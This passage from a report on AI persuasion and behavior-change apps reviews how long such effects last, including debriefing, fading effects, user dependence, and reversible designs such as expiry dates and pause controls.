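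Other studies suggest that the effects of a detailed debriefing can last at least several days. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led some participants to believe in an event that never happened to them. The share who believed in it fell from 52% before the debriefing to 7% just after it, and was 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* found that belief in invented news stories had declined a week after a detailed debriefing. Some people still remembered the events in the stories but no longer believed the memories. A company that announces only that it has "rolled back a recent update" gives its users something closer to the standard debriefing than to a detailed one.

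A correction can also overshoot. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, Costello and colleagues had an AI raise people's belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. A second conversation, which rebutted the AI's false claims, then lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. One participant who began at 49% confidence that the government was spreading chemtrails rose to 99%, then fell to 10%. Since nearly all the theories were false, this was a good result, but it didn't restore people's original beliefs.

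Corrections apply to claims that someone can show to be false. If the sleep app wrongly told a customer that her sleep was damaging her heart, the company could correct the claim, but she might still be more anxious about her health than before. If the app got her used to checking it at 2 a.m., there may be no false statement to correct.

### Effects that fade by themselves

Much of the effect of a single conversation fades with time. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) resurveyed people who had discussed political issues with AI, debaters or canvassers five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI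 had persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

More of an effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that two-fifths of an effect was left after a month. In the 400-person study *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with AI increased participants' intellectual humility, and the gain was the same size 14 days later. These experiments changed different things in different people, so their results don't form a single curve of how effects fade over time.

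When an intervention's effects fade, unwanted influence is easier to reverse, but benefits are also less likely to last. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor initially corrected misconceptions better than a textbook did, but its lead had narrowed after two months. Both groups still had more accurate beliefs than a neutral control group.

An app that sends a message every week can renew an effect before it fades. In a hypothetical example, each message shifts a user's view by 1 point, and a fifth of the total shift wears off each week. The total would level off at about 5 points, when each new message only replaces what has worn off. Ten weeks after the last message, about half a point would remain. The example assumes that people never tire of the messages, which probably overstates the effect, but it shows why measuring the effect of one conversation can understate the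 effect of repeated ones.

### What people do after the prompts stop

Changes in behavior may persist after the prompts stop, but the evidence is weak. *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) combined trials that measured physical activity when a digital program ended and again later. The average benefit was small, at 0.14 standard deviations when the program ended and 0.13 at the last follow-up, with no clear decline over time. However, the later figure was not statistically significant, and in many trials it was unclear whether participants had lost access to the websites, apps and reminders. There may also have been no clear decline because the programs had little effect in the first place.

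Some of the best evidence that an intervention's effects can persist comes from household energy use. *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues) analyzes 38 field experiments of a nudge to save energy. When a resident moved out, the nudge stopped for that home, but half of the energy savings remained. The new resident had not formed the old one's habits, so the savings probably came from changes to the home, such as more efficient equipment. A sleep agent could have a similar effect if it persuaded a customer to buy blackout curtains, which would keep working after she deleted the app.

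After prompts stop, a person can also be worse off in some ways than if the prompts had never begun. In *Spillover effects of reminder nudges in complex environments* (2024), 1,542 people had to keep up with several tasks in a computer game. Reminders helped with the tasks they mentioned but led people to neglect others. After the reminders ended, the benefit shrank while the neglect continued, so the reminders no longer increased the number of tasks completed overall. Results from a short game may not generalize well to months of daily life, but they are evidence against assuming that people return to where they started.

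### When someone relies on the system

A user who has handed a task to an app may have stopped doing it herself. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* describes researchers testing a stress-management chatbot on themselves. When the scheduled reminders stopped, they used the chatbot much less. Only one continued the exercises, which had become part of how she coped. The others kept using methods they had known for years, so losing the reminders may have made little difference to them.

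People can also get worse at a skill while they have help with it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) had participants judge whether information was true before, during and after getting help from a chatbot, over four weeks. Their unaided accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points a week at the start of sessions and by about 7.7 points a week right after they used the chatbot. The study suggests that dependence or tiredness within a session explains part of the difference.

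These findings show that people may rely on such systems, but not how much harm a sudden shutdown would do. The harm probably depends on what the person gave up. Losing a reminder to take a walk would do less harm than losing a safeguard. Someone who turned off her own medication alarm because an app took over could miss doses without knowing it, and someone who believes an app is watching for signs of a suicidal crisis could wait for a call that never comes.

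How a service should end also depends on who ends it. If a user asks an app to stop, it should stop at once, because reducing the prompts gradually would mean still prompting someone who has refused. If the company wants to end the service, it should warn the user, reduce the prompts over a few weeks and give her a list of her current reminders so she can set them up elsewhere. The same applies when the company reverses a change she has come to depend on.

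### Designs that keep changes reversible

Companies can make a change easier to reverse by planning for reversal when they introduce it. Several of the tools below exist in some form, but mostly for fixing technical faults or for other kinds of intervention.

| Design | How a sleep agent could use it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | After two weeks, ask the customer whether to keep the walking reminder | None from the trials described here |
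| Expiry date | Remove the reminder after a month unless she renews it | Oralytics replaced schedules older than two weeks, but did not compare this with keeping them |
| Saved versions | Restore the rules and instructions from a date she chooses | OpenAI and the Oralytics team used saved versions after problems, but not at a user's request |
| Pause control | Stop all reminders for a week without deleting them | None from the trials described here |
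| Scheduled break | Send no reminders for several weeks each year | A field experiment on saving energy found that appeals regained their effect after a gap |

An expiry date removes a change even if the user ignores it, which an undo button doesn't do, so the company can't treat her silence as approval. But useful reminders expire too, and renewing them takes her time. The company also has to decide what replaces an expired rule. The Oralytics team set the two-week limit because its experts thought older information might be too stale to use, but the replacement schedule meant more prompts than average. A designer who wants expiry to protect users should choose a replacement that sends fewer prompts.

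A pause button can mislead users if it stops only the messages. The sleep agent could keep collecting the customer's data during the pause and have new rules ready when she returned. In a system that pools users' data, other people's data would keep changing the rule even if the company collected none of hers. A proper pause would save the current rule, stop collecting her data unless she agreed otherwise, and show her any changes to the rule before the reminders resumed.

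Scheduled breaks could benefit the company as well as the user. *Moral suasion and economic incentives* reports a field experiment in which households received appeals to save electricity at peak hours. The appeals became less effective with repetition but recovered after a long enough gap. Financial incentives had larger effects that faded little, and they led to new habits. Sleep reminders are more like the appeals than the financial incentives, so a break might make them work better.

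A long enough break also lets the customer see how she sleeps without the reminders. By the same arithmetic as in the 70-night comparison, she could detect only a difference of more than an hour with one week off and one week on, and a difference of about half an hour with four weeks of each. If she sleeps about as well during the break, she can try doing without the reminders, since they may never have helped or may already have given her a habit she can keep up alone.
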